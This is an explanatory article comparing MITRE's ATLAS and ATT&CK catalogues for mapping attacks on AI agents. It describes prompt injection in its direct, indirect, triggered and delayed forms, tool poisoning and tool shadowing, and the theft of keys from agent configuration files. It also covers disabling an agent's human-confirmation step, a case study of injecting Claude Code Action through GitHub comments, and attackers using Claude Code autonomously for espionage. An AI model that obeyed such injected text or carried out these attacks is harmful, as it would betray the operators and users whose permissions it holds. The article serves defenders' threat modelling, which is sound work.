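# MITRE ATLAS and ATT&amp;CK together: attacks on AI agents from prompt injection to movement through the cloud

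## ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS and the parts of an AI agent

MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS are public catalogues of the ways attackers break into and misuse computer systems. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains both. ATT&CK covers conventional intrusions into computers, networks and cloud services. ATLAS (the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), which MITRE built on ATT&CK's structure, covers attacks on systems that contain a machine-learning model. Security teams use the catalogues to describe incidents in terms other organisations will recognise, decide what to watch for, and plan tests of their own defences.

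Describing an attack on an AI agent can require both ATLAS and ATT&CK. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, which are functions such as sending an email, querying a database or running code. The attacker may begin with prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. ATLAS covers that step. If the agent runs in a company's cloud account, the attacker may go on to steal a credential and create a new user. Intruders did this long before language models existed, and ATT&CK covers those steps. Mike Cunningham and Marissa Dotter of MITRE write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that a second catalogue is needed because traditional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

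### How the catalogues are built

Each catalogue is built around a large table, which MITRE calls a matrix. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at one stage, such as Initial Access (a first foothold in the target system) or Persistence (keeping that foothold through restarts and changed passwords). The column lists techniques, which are ways to achieve that aim, and every technique has an identifier. In ATT&CK, T1550 is Use Alternate Authentication Material, which includes logging in with a stolen token instead of a password. In ATLAS, AML.T0051 is LLM (large language model) Prompt Injection. A technique can serve more than one aim. For example, an attacker may jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its safety rules) to evade a defence or to gain extra permissions.

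Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower variants. AI Agent Tool Poisoning, AML.T0110 in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has three. In Definition and Instructions, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn how to use the tool. In Implementation, the attacker changes the tool's code, so that an email tool, for example, sends the message as asked but silently blind-copies the attacker. In Runtime Response, the tool returns manipulative text along with its results. The division is useful to defenders because poisoned code works even if the model behaves perfectly, so a defender who inspects only what the model read and wrote may find nothing wrong.

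A mitigation is a defensive measure and also has an identifier. AML.M0026, for instance, limits a privileged agent to the permissions its task requires. A case study is ATLAS's record of one attack, with its actor, target and date, and MITRE marks each as an Incident or an Exercise. In the earliest-numbered case study, an exercise, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks trained a stand-in for their own detector of malware traffic, then adjusted samples until the detector missed them. In another, an incident, an unknown party submitted mutated copies of a ransomware program to the virus-sharing site VirusTotal. ATT&CK files comparable material under campaigns, attacker groups and software. Mapping an attack means giving each of its steps the identifier of the technique it uses, from one catalogue or both.

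ATT&CK and ATLAS differ a good deal in size. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix is the relevant one for cloud attacks. ATT&CK also has separate matrices for mobile phones and industrial control systems.

| | ATT&CK v20, Enterprise (October 2026) | ATLAS 2026.07 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 227 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 37 |

The ATT&CK figures come from the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), which also lists 57 Enterprise campaigns. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security certification company EC-Council, reports 68 ATLAS case studies.

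These numbers change between releases. ATT&CK Enterprise had 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Earlier mappings use Defense Evasion as a single tactic. ATLAS changes more often because MITRE now releases it monthly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, lists 84 techniques for the November 2025 release, compared with 101 in July 2026.

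Much of the new material concerns agents. MITRE labels each ATLAS technique and sub-technique with the kinds of system it applies to, and 27 of the 178 are labeled only "Agentic AI". All but one of those date from the end of September 2025 or later. The exception, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), dates from 2023. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) notes that it was called LLM Plugin Compromise until 2025. An ATLAS mapping from early 2025 is therefore probably too coarse for an attack on an agent.

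### What counts as evidence

The ATT&CK matrix "only documents observed real-world behaviors", according to MITRE's *Get Started*, which warns that attackers may well do things nobody has documented yet. ATLAS is less strict, since it also draws on what Filigran's *MITRE ATLAS*, a vendor's catalogue page, describes as "realistic demonstrations from AI red teams and security groups". A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses before real attackers do.

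To keep the two sorts of evidence apart, MITRE gives every ATLAS technique a maturity grade. As MITRE defines them in the release notes of September 2025:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration against a realistic AI system.
- **Realized** means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

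In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, 68 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques are Realized, 92 are Demonstrated and 18 are Feasible. MITRE therefore records no use by a real attacker for about three in five of them.

The grades can differ within a single technique. Tool poisoning is Realized through a tool's code, Demonstrated through its description, and only Feasible through its responses. Prompt injection as a whole is Realized, and so is its direct form, in which the attacker types to the model. The indirect form, in which the model reads the attacker's text in a web page or document, is Demonstrated, although it matters most for agents that read outsiders' content. A reader who looks up only the parent technique will therefore get the wrong grade for the indirect form.

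The looser rule suits some uses of the catalogue better than others. A team that wants to rank threats by how often they occur will get little help from a laboratory result, and even a Realized grade shows only that some attacker has used the technique, not how often. But agents are new, victims do not always publish what happened to them, and a working demonstration can be copied, so defenders who waited for incidents would have little to prepare from. The grades are a reasonable compromise, and Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by them. Readers using both catalogues should bear in mind that a behaviour may be missing from ATT&CK only because nobody has reported it, and that ATLAS may list a technique only because researchers have made it work.

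### Inside an agent

A company might run a customer-support agent in its cloud account. The agent reads incoming tickets, looks customers up in a database and replies by email. Five parts matter to an attacker.

The first is the model. A language model only takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email itself, but it can write a request to send one in a format that other software recognises.

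A model's context window is the text it can read at any moment. The support agent's context window holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the definitions of the available tools, the ticket, and whatever the tools have returned so far. Some agents also have a memory, where notes are stored so that software can copy text from them into the context of later sessions. Everything in the window can affect what the model writes next. MITRE notes in its entry on poisoned definitions that a tool's description can do so even if the agent never calls that tool.

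An agent acts through tools. The model writes a tool's name and inputs, and an ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the context window. The model then writes its next step. The support agent might repeat this loop three times for one ticket, to look up the customer, look up the order and send the reply. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and MITRE counts thousands of publicly available MCP servers.

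The program carries out each request under an agent identity, which is the account, role or token it uses to access the database and the mail server. An agent usually either borrows the permissions of the one user it acts for or has its own account. MITRE advises that an agent with borrowed permissions should never be able to do what the user could not. An agent with its own account often has more access than any single user because it serves many people. The second arrangement is riskier because, for example, an agent with access to the customer database may read tickets from people who have no access to it.

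The last part is the host, which is the machine, container or cloud service that runs the program. It has files, network connections and settings. It often also holds passwords and keys, because developers put them in the agent's configuration files for convenience. MITRE covers this under Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083). An attacker who reads such a file can log in to the database directly, without going through the model.

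### Why a model mixes up instructions and data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a database can accept a query and its search terms through separate inputs, so a customer name that looks like a command does no harm.

The program joins the system prompt, the tool definitions, the ticket and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the language model processes all of it with the same network. Markers show where the operator's text stops and the ticket starts. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from training examples to give more weight to what follows some of them. Further training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a ticket, but it cannot rule this out, because nothing in the mechanism prevents it.

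Better markers would not solve the problem either, because acting on requests found in data is often the agent's job. An ordinary request in a support ticket, such as "Please send the invoice to my new address", may come from the customer or from a thief. The model has to judge from the wording, which an attacker can choose.

Under Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000), MITRE describes how attackers also look for the delimiters that an application uses to separate retrieved text from the user's prompt, so that they can later use them to confuse the model. In several ATLAS mitigations, MITRE assumes that the model will sometimes fail. One (AML.M0021) is to instruct the model to treat outside content as untrusted data, but that instruction is in the same context window as the attack, and MITRE recommends pairing it with separate checks. Two others do not depend on the model's judgement. AML.M0030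 restricts tool use once untrusted text has entered the context, for example by asking a person to confirm, and AML.M0033 checks tool inputs and outputs with software outside the agent.

### Roles, tokens, management APIs and audit logs

What an attacker can do with a misled agent depends on the cloud account the agent runs in. Describing this requires four terms from cloud computing.

A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The support agent's role might allow it only to read one database and send mail. To use a role, a program presents an access token, a string of characters that services accept in place of a password, usually for a limited time. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, which is convenient for software but also makes them worth stealing. MITRE notes that AI services commonly rely on such tokens (AML.T0091.000).

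An API (application programming interface) is a set of requests that one program can send to another. Customers use a cloud provider's management API, such as Microsoft's Azure Resource Manager, to run their account, which includes starting machines, adding users and changing permissions. How far an attack can spread depends partly on whether the attacker's token works with this API or only with an ordinary data service. An attacker whose token only opens the customer database can steal customer records, but one whose token the management API accepts may be able to list everything else in the account, or create a new user and use it to get back in later.

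The provider's audit log (CloudTrail on Amazon's cloud) records which identity made each such request, when, and from what address. It is the main source for reconstructing a conventional cloud intrusion, but it does not record the text that led an agent's model to make a request. If the support agent changes a permission, the entry shows the agent's role and the change, and it looks the same whether the request came from an employee or a planted ticket. MITRE therefore also recommends AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), which covers the model's inputs and outputs and the agent's intermediate steps, tool use and identity.

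### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

In the example so far, the victim owns the agent. Attackers also use AI to write malware or run an intrusion, and in those cases the victim may own no AI. The two situations are easy to confuse because both are called "AI attacks" and people map both to MITRE's catalogues.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what the second kind looks like. It uses ATT&CK v18 to classify what 832 accounts asked Claude to do. Anthropic had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study records 13,873 actions across all 14 tactics in that version of ATT&CK. Most of the work was preparation, with about 69% of the accounts using the model to develop capabilities, chiefly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement,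 which means moving from the system first reached to control of another. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught using its own products and knew enough about to do the mapping. It also cannot show how often anyone attacks an agent, because the attackers in these cases used the model as a tool. In the most extreme case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools and had it carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself. The group used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts did. It differed from them because Claude Code chained the steps together autonomously. Guru and colleagues observed that ATT&CK v18 had no identifier for this. MITRE has since added what it calls AI-focused and AI-enabled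 techniques in v20.

Both catalogues include attacks on both sides of this line. MITRE says the additions to ATT&CK v20 include a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and ATLAS has an entry for attackers who use a language model to generate malicious commands (AML.T0102). An identifier alone therefore does not show which kind of attack took place. It is more useful to ask who gave the agent its task and whose permissions it used. Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103) still falls in between, because the attacker starts their own agent inside the victim's systems and lets it work with the access it finds there.

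## Where the two catalogues overlap

Some attacker behaviour appears in both catalogues. Using a stolen access token, for example, is T1550.001 in ATT&CK and AML.T0091.000 in ATLAS. MITRE marks many of these pairs in the published ATLAS data file, a structured text version of the catalogue that security software can read. An entry can have an "attack-reference" field, which holds the identifier and web address of an ATT&CK page. Analysts can use these links to get from one catalogue to the other. A missing link often means that a step is specific to AI, but the links have too many gaps and errors to be reliable on their own.

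### How ATLAS marks the overlap

The two sets of tactics are nearly the same, with 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics linked to an ATT&CK tactic. The exceptions are AI Model Access (AML.TA0000), in which the attacker gains some form of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001), in which the attacker prepares an attack on a model, for example by training a stand-in to practise on. The sets are alike because MITRE imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK Enterprise v9, along with several techniques used in its case studies, according to its release notes *October 2021* (2021). MITRE apparently dropped some of these tactics and later restored them, since the current file dates Credential Access to October 2023 and Lateral Movement to October 2025.

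A linked tactic can still be narrower in ATLAS. MITRE describes Defense Evasion there as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, and Discovery as learning about the victim's AI environment.

The techniques have much less in common. MITRE gives each ATLAS technique one or more of four platform labels: Predictive AI (models that classify or forecast), Generative AI (models that produce text or images), Agentic AI and Enterprise. The Enterprise label goes mostly to steps that take place in ordinary computer systems or in the attacker's own preparations, such as phishing or renting servers. In the July 2026 file, links and labels go together closely:

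| Platform label | Techniques and sub-techniques | With an ATT&CK link | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, alone or with others | 61 | 36 | 25 |
| Agentic AI only | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Any other AI label or mix | 90 | 1 | 89 |
| Total | 178 | 37 | 141 |

The only link outside the Enterprise row belongs to Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001), which MITRE labels Predictive AI. That label is probably a mistake, because the entry covers stolen browser cookies that let an attacker into chat histories and agent control panels, and its parent technique is labeled Enterprise.

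None of the 27 agent-only entries links to ATT&CK, although several describe familiar attacker behaviour applied to AI agents. In Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0083), for example, an attacker reads keys that a developer left in an agent's settings file. Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055), which covers credentials left in plaintext files generally, does link to ATT&CK, at T1552. A defender who looks up only the agent entry won't find the link to T1552, even though an exposed key is the same problem in any file.

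The 37 links lead to 33 different ATT&CK identifiers, while Enterprise v20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE seems to copy a conventional technique into ATLAS when a case study needs it, as it did in 2021, rather than try to cover whole intrusions. An analyst who uses only ATLAS will therefore lack identifiers for some of what the attacker does in the cloud account. For example, the 33 do not include ATT&CK's Create Account (T1136), which covers making a new user.

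But the overlap is growing. Fifteen of the 37 linked entries date from October 2025 or later, including token theft, copying credentials from a computer's memory, and escaping from a container to its host machine. Eighteen of the 27 agent-only entries date from the same period. It makes sense that both groups grew together, because an agent has tokens and a host to steal from, whereas an image classifier may have neither.

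### A copied technique, a widened one and a new one

A link shows that two entries are related but not how. Three ATLAS entries illustrate the range.

MITRE brought the technique Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000) into ATLAS from ATT&CK. An attacker steals a token from a user or service and uses it instead of logging in. The attacker does not have to mislead a model, and the service that accepts the token does not have to contain one. The ATLAS and ATT&CK identifiers each describe this step fully.

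Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) shares its name with ATT&CK technique T1189 and links to it, but covers more. In ATT&CK, a person visits a website and the site attacks the browser. MITRE's ATLAS version also includes an AI agent that fetches a page containing a prompt injection for its user. Updating the browser fixes the flaw that a malicious site exploits, but an agent can follow injected instructions even when all its software is up to date. An analyst who follows the link to T1189 will therefore find only some of the defences an agent needs.

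The Drive-by Compromise entry also has only the Enterprise label, so a reader who filters ATLAS for Agentic AI will not see it. Yet MITRE notes in its entry on poisoned data sources (AML.T0099) that content an agent retrieves directly from an attacker's website may count as Drive-by Compromise instead.

LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) has no link to an ATT&CK technique, and ATLAS labels it Generative AI and Agentic AI. The step consists entirely of a model acting on text.

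A quick way to judge how far an ATLAS entry overlaps with ATT&CK is to remove every mention of a model or an agent and see what remains. Application Access Token remains intact, Drive-by Compromise remains in part, and nothing remains of Prompt Injection. This test takes longer than looking up the entry's link to ATT&CK, but it works even where MITRE has left that field empty.

For techniques in both catalogues, the ATLAS maturity grades evidently reflect evidence from attacks on AI systems, not from intrusions in general. ATT&CK includes only behaviour that someone has observed, so every linked technique should have been used in real attacks. Yet MITRE grades 17 of the 37 linked ATLAS entries as Demonstrated and two as Feasible. One of the 17 is OS Credential Dumping (AML.T0090), the theft of passwords and keys from a computer's memory, which intruders have practised for decades. Application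 Access Token is also graded only Demonstrated in ATLAS, but that is no reason to delay protecting tokens.

### What ATT&CK has added about AI

ATT&CK has also been expanding its coverage of AI. Version 19, released in April 2026, added the techniques Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, a comparison of v18 and v19 by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives their full text.

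Under Query Public AI Services, an attacker uses a public chatbot to gather and sort information about a target, such as its employees, its software, or embarrassing details that could be used for extortion. Generate Content covers material such as phishing messages, fake job advertisements, cloned voices and forged identity documents, but not malicious code. MITRE defines this technique by what is produced, so it also applies when the attacker writes the material by hand or pays someone else to make it.

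Both techniques concern preparation, in which the attacker uses AI and the victim may have none. They help describe how a phishing campaign came about, but not an attack on an agent.

Another v19 addition comes closer. It covers invisible Unicode characters, which attackers use to hide malicious code. MITRE mentions that some may also use them to hide prompt injections in emails or documents. Those injections target a model, but they are only one example in a technique about concealment. ATLAS has a separate technique for hiding injected text, LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068), which also covers tiny or background-coloured lettering and instructions inside the pixels of an image.

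The v19 additions created overlap that ATLAS does not mark. ATT&CK's new entry on audio-visual content and ATLAS's Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) both cover synthetic voices and video, but in July the ATLAS entry still had no link to the ATT&CK one. The count of 37 therefore understates the overlap.

MITRE goes further in version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October 2026, announcing "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for the Enterprise matrix in the release notes. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a free study aid for security exams, Rees counts nine additions, "including AI prompt injection". MITRE counted 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in v19, and the net growth since then is also nine.

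ATT&CK therefore now has an entry for prompt injection, though it is less certain whether the entry covers the injection of an agent. The term "prompt injection" applies both to talking a chatbot into an embarrassing answer and to planting text that makes an agent send out files. ATLAS separates these cases better. Besides the direct and indirect forms, it has a sub-technique for text triggered by an event in the victim's systems, such as an incoming email. A team mapping an attack on an agent should use ATT&CK's new identifier in addition to AML.T0051 and its sub-techniques.

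If MITRE kept to its own rule, the addition means that by October it had at least one report of a real attacker using prompt injection. This is only modest new evidence, because ATLAS had already graded the direct form as Realized in July. It does not show that indirect injection has reached the same grade.

Before v20, ATT&CK dealt only with conventional intrusions, so an analyst trying to find where the AI-specific part of an attack ends could treat any step with an ATT&CK identifier as conventional. Now the analyst also has to check whether the ATT&CK description depends on an AI model.

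### Where the links fail

The largest mismatch is between versions. ATT&CK v19 replaced Defense Evasion with Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS 2026.07, released three months later, still has the old tactic and links it to TA0005. iThome's *MITRE*, a Taiwanese news page, reports that this identifier now belongs to Stealth and that Defense Impairment is TA0112. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), Stealth covers cases where security tools keep running but fail to detect the attacker, while Defense Impairment covers cases where the attacker disables them, alters logs or interferes with multi-factor authentication.

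An attacker who changes an agent's configuration so that it no longer asks a person before acting (AML.T0081) has disabled a safeguard, which is closer to Defense Impairment than to Stealth. But ATLAS has no tactic that links to Defense Impairment. A team that converted its ATLAS mappings to ATT&CK automatically would file all its Defense Evasion steps under Stealth (TA0005), and its report would show no impaired defences. A check for dead links would not find the error, because the TA0005 link still leads to a valid page.

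The change disrupted individual techniques less. According to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a vendor's guide, most technique identifiers stayed the same and only the tactic changed. MITRE also provides a crosswalk, a table that shows where each technique went. Some identifiers did change, however. Hermes Codex, an unsigned analysis site, reports that MITRE merged Impair Defenses (T1562) into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). No ATLAS entry links to T1562, so the merger breaks no links from ATLAS. The link from ATLAS's Impersonation (AML.T0073) to T1656 may be out of date, because the changelog lists a technique with the same subject among the v19 additions, which suggests that MITRE has given the ATT&CK technique a new identifier.

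Other faults have nothing to do with versions:

- Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106), which means using a software flaw to steal passwords or keys, links to T1211. That was ATT&CK's technique for using a flaw to get past security software. The right target is T1212.
- Web Session Cookie (AML.T0091.001) sends readers to AML.T0103 for the theft of the cookie. AML.T0103 is Deploy AI Agent, and the theft is AML.T0113.
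- User Execution (AML.T0011) has no link, but its sub-technique Malicious Link has one to T1204, which is ATT&CK's User Execution.
- Domains (AML.T0008.002) mentions its ATT&CK counterpart only in the description, where software that reads the link field will miss it.

The wrong links are more dangerous than the missing ones because an analyst who finds an empty field knows to search, while one who follows the link from AML.T0106 gets a plausible identifier for the wrong behaviour.

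A missing link to ATT&CK is not a reliable sign that a technique is new. In Reverse Shell (AML.T0072), the victim's machine opens a connection to the attacker, who then uses it to control the machine. The description mentions no model and the entry is labelled Enterprise, but it has no link. Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) also lacks one, although MITRE refers the reader in the text to ATT&CK's entire Exfiltration tactic. These two are among the 25 unlinked Enterprise entries, some of which do depend on AI. In Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000), for example, a language model holds the conversation with the victim.

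### One catalogue or two

Faults like these are a practical argument for merging the catalogues. Merging would remove the links between them that can go stale, and would give a stolen token one identifier. At present, one response team may record the theft as T1550.001 and another as AML.T0091.000, and software that compares their reports may fail to match the two. ATT&CK v20 adds to the problem because MITRE must now keep two accounts of prompt injection consistent.

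If the two catalogues merged, AI techniques could have their own matrix instead of being added to the Enterprise one. ATT&CK already has separate matrices for mobile phones and industrial control systems, each with its own tactics. A fourth matrix for AI could keep the ATLAS tactics AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging as they are.

The main objection is that ATT&CK documents only observed behaviour, and its users rely on that rule. The rule would exclude 110 of ATLAS's 178 techniques and sub-techniques. Coverage of agents would suffer most, because only eight of the 27 agent-only entries are Realized. The other 19 include manipulating agents' configuration files and using a victim's own agent as a channel for the attacker's commands.

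A merger could distort how ATT&CK's present users measure their defences, even if MITRE kept ATLAS's maturity grades and let readers filter by them, as supporters could propose. Many organisations count how many ATT&CK techniques they can detect, and anyone who forgot to set the filter would count laboratory results alongside documented intrusions.

The catalogues also change at different speeds. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, when MITRE and the security company Zenity added a first group of agent techniques. By July 2026 the combined total had risen from 112 to 178. ATT&CK Enterprise, which is more than three times as large, grew by nine between v19 and v20. MITRE could update an AI matrix monthly and the rest twice a year, but then references between the matrices would go out of date, much as the links do now.

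The two catalogues also have different audiences. ATLAS includes printed patterns that confuse a camera's image recognition, and ways to find out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Someone investigating a cloud intrusion rarely needs either. A merged catalogue could use platform labels to filter these entries out, but filters can also hide relevant entries, as the label on Drive-by Compromise shows.

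On balance, two catalogues are better for now, mainly because much of what defenders need to know about agents still comes from demonstrations rather than real attacks. The duplication is a nuisance, but better links would remove most of it. Each link could specify the ATT&CK version it refers to and whether the ATLAS technique is the same as its counterpart, narrower or wider. The catalogues can also share tools. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) plans plugins that would add simulated attacks on AI systems to Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating attackers. If real attackers take up more of the agent techniques, the case for separation will weaken, because fewer entries would fail ATT&CK's test and a fourth ATT&CK matrix would be simpler.

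## Prompt injection as initial access

An attacker who wants to misuse someone else's agent has to get text in front of its model. With the customer-support agent, that can be as easy as opening a ticket. Whether this counts as breaking in is less clear, since the attacker has stolen no password and run no program. In ATLAS, MITRE describes LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) as a possible "initial access vector" but lists it only under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code, so an analyst who looks for the start of an attack in the Initial Access column will not find it.

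### How the text gets in

The attacker first places the text, for example by filling in the ticket form. The ticket system stores it like any other complaint, and the attacker has gained nothing yet.

When the agent starts work on the ticket, the victim's own software copies the text into the context window. The software has permission to do this, so a firewall or login check detects nothing unusual. An agent that handles every ticket will certainly read this one, but it will read a page among thousands in a document store only if a search returns that page.

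If the model treats the injected text as an instruction, its next output serves the attacker, for example by requesting a tool call that nobody at the company wanted.

The attack works only if the injected text reaches the model and the model follows it, so its success rate is the product of the two probabilities. Suppose the text reaches the context window in 20% of sessions and the model follows it in 5% of those. The attack then works in 1% of sessions, and a defence that halves either figure halves the success rate.

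An attacker can improve both figures by preparing well. In one ATLAS case study (AML.CS0067), researchers attacked a lab installation of Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in response to events on the code-hosting site GitHub. They read the software's code to learn which tools the agent had and which events would start it. They then wrote a prompt that looked like a compliance task and put it in GitHub content that the agent processes, such as a comment. The software added the prompt to Claude's context window, and Claude followed it. MITRE gives each of these steps its own identifier and places the prompt's arrival under Initial Access and Claude's response under Execution.

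### Direct, indirect and triggered injection

ATLAS has three sub-techniques for prompt injection: direct (AML.T0051.000), indirect (AML.T0051.001) and triggered (AML.T0051.002). Some attackers who use direct injection only want harmful content from the model, while others want a foothold in the system behind it. They may use a public chatbot or a user's stolen API key, which MITRE notes can let them insert messages into that user's conversations.

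Indirect injections can arrive in web pages, documents, database records and images. The attacker may target the system or its user, who often cannot see the injected text.

MITRE added the triggered form of prompt injection in November 2025. The trigger can be a user's action or an event such as an incoming email, which can start an agent without anyone asking it to. ATLAS has a separate entry for attackers who look for such triggers in advance (AML.T0084.002).

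These forms overlap. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how the text reaches the model, while "triggered" describes what sets off the injection, so an email that starts an agent on arrival is both indirect and triggered. In the Claude Code Action case, a GitHub event would start the agent, but MITRE recorded the injection as indirect and mentioned the trigger only as something the researchers had discovered beforehand. Counting case studies by sub-technique will therefore probably understate how many attacks need no user. Recording whether a person was present would help, because someone who has asked an agent to summarise a page may notice it behaving oddly, but nobody may be watching when an email starts an agent at night.

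The attacker can also write a trigger into the text, telling the model to wait for a keyword or for the user's next message before acting. ATLAS calls this Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094). It gets around a control that blocks tools only during the turn in which untrusted text arrives. To prevent this, the block has to last as long as the text remains in the context window.

### Where the text can wait

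ATLAS has separate entries for the places where an attacker can leave text. ATT&CK v20 also has a prompt-injection entry, according to Rees, but a mapping should still show how the text arrived. Older ATT&CK techniques are the closest candidates for describing that delivery.

| Where the text waits | ATLAS tactic | ATLAS maturity | Nearest older ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing application (AML.T0093) | Initial Access, Persistence | Demonstrated | Phishing (T1566) or Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
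| Web page (AML.T0078) | Initial Access | Demonstrated | Drive-by Compromise (T1189) |
| Data behind a tool (AML.T0099) | Persistence | Feasible | None close; Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) if a supplier provides the data |
| Poisoned tool (AML.T0110) | Persistence | Realized | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) |

Any public-facing application that accepts text from outsiders could be an entry point for prompt injection. MITRE lists email, shared documents, ticketing systems, and images, such as invoices, from which the system extracts text. A malicious email to an agent resembles phishing, but MITRE described all phishing in ATT&CK v18 as "electronically delivered social engineering", with variants that use attachments, links, messaging services and phone calls. An email containing a prompt injection does not need a person to open it, and it may contain no link or file for a mail scanner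 to examine. Training staff to spot suspicious messages does not help if only the agent reads them.

Prompt injection through a ticket form looks more like Exploit Public-Facing Application, which involves a weakness in an internet-facing system. MITRE describes that weakness as a software bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration. The form may have no such weakness, since it is meant to accept text. The weakness is in the agent behind it, which may not be reachable from the internet. ATLAS's version of the technique (AML.T0049) also mentions design vulnerabilities, and an agent that mixes instructions with data arguably has one. An analyst who records only this technique may still send engineers to fix a form that works correctly.

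ATT&CK's Drive-by Compromise doesn't cover web pages that influence an agent through ordinary text without attacking the browser. ATLAS also has an entry for pages that bait an agent into clicking a button or copying code, AI Agent Clickbait (AML.T0100), which MITRE lists under Execution.

Zenity, which contributed to the clickbait entry, gives a hypothetical example in which a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page, follows instructions hidden in the page's metadata, downloads a file and passes it to an internal tool. A company can send its agents' web traffic through the same filters as its employees', but filters that look for malware and known malicious addresses could still miss a harmful sentence. Zenity overstates the problem when it says traditional web security controls would never inspect such activity because no human interaction occurred.

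**Data behind a tool.** An attacker can also plant text in data that an agent looks up, such as internal documents, source code or customer records, and may word it so that it comes up in common searches. MITRE calls this AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning and lists it only under Persistence. That fits an attacker who is already inside and changes a record in order to stay, but it fits less well when changing the record is the first step, because there is no foothold to keep. MITRE says AML.T0093, which is listed under Initial Access, may also apply if the text came in through a public-facing application.

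ATT&CK v18 has no Initial Access technique that closely matches prompt injection. Supply Chain Compromise covers products that an attacker alters before the customer receives them. An analyst could stretch it to cover an outside data service that the agent consults, but not a changed record in the victim's own database. Content Injection (T1659), despite its similar name, covers tampering with network traffic on its way to the victim.

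The Feasible grade for poisoned tool data is little reassurance, because MITRE grades a similar ATLAS technique, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), as Demonstrated. RAG Poisoning covers document stores used for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the store and adds relevant passages to the model's context. The two entries overlap so much that the grade may depend on which one the analyst chooses.

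ATT&CK's Supply Chain Compromise technique fits a poisoned tool well if the attacker has changed the tool's code. It fits a poisoned description less well, since the description may contain no malicious code. MITRE describes "tool shadowing", in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. An investigator who examined only the trusted tool would find nothing wrong with it. Supply Chain Compromise also fits poisoned responses badly, because ATT&CK defines it as tampering before delivery, and a remotely hosted tool can start returning poisoned responses long after the customer has connected to it.

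A full ATLAS mapping of a poisoned tool needs a second entry to show how the tool got in, usually AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), which falls under Initial Access. An attacker may also publish a harmless tool, wait for people to adopt it and then add malicious code in an update (AML.T0109), so checking a tool only at installation is not enough. If a package presented as an agent tool just installs ordinary malware, MITRE suggests treating it as a conventional supply-chain compromise rather than an AI-specific one.

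### What the foothold consists of

A conventional break-in usually leaves the attacker with a way back in, such as a working password or a program running on the victim's machine. A successful prompt injection instead gives the attacker influence over what the model writes next. The attacker has no process or account of their own and acts only through the agent's tools, under the agent's identity.

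This influence is unreliable because the model may ignore the text or follow only part of it. The attacker also often writes the instructions in advance and does not see what the agent does unless it sends something back.

The influence may also be brief. MITRE notes that the effects can last throughout a session, but if the support agent opens a new context window for each ticket, they end with the ticket. Long conversations give the attacker more time. If an agent shares a chat channel with several colleagues, one malicious message can affect its later replies to all of them. An attacker who gets instructions into the agent's memory can affect future sessions too.

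An attacker can do serious damage even with a weak, short-lived foothold. In its entry on agents that run on a user's computer (AML.T0112.000), MITRE notes that an attacker who controls such an agent effectively has the agent's access, which may include running commands, reading files and managing credentials. A single tool call can take only seconds, so the agent's permissions may matter more than how long the session lasts.

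Removing the attacker also works differently, because changing passwords doesn't remove injected text from a ticket. Ending the agent's session stops the text's influence, but a new session may read the same ticket and follow the injected instructions again. Other agents in the company may also read the text until somebody deletes it. This is a good reason to file AML.T0093 under Persistence as well as Initial Access, as MITRE does.

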